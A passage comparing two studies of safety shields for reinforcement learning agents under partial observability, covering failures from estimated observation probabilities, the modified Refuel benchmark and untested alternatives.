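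The failures might come from an incomplete graph. Scarbro and Mangal computed the shield from their single best estimate of the observation probabilities, while the test runs used other values from the intervals. If an observation never occurred in the data for some state, its estimated probability there is zero, but its interval allows a small positive probability. If the observation occurred in that state during a test run, the tracker would wrongly rule out the state, just as it ruled out a room when the model omitted the unnoticed swaps.

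Scarbro and Mangal also found that a trained agent could solve the original Refuel problem almost perfectly without a shield, so they hid the fuel level and the crash signal to make it harder. This suggests that the many unshielded violations in the 2022 study depend partly on the learners and rewards it used. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the agent in the 2026 test had a memory of ten steps and was rewarded for staying safe, not for reaching a goal.

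Neither group compared a shielded learner with one that receives a separate cost signal for violations, a common alternative to shielding. Neither trained a learner behind a support-based shield with a deliberately wrong graph. In the 2022 study, the largest model on which an agent trained behind a single undivided shield had 5,976 states, and the agent's policy network had at most a few hundred nodes per layer.
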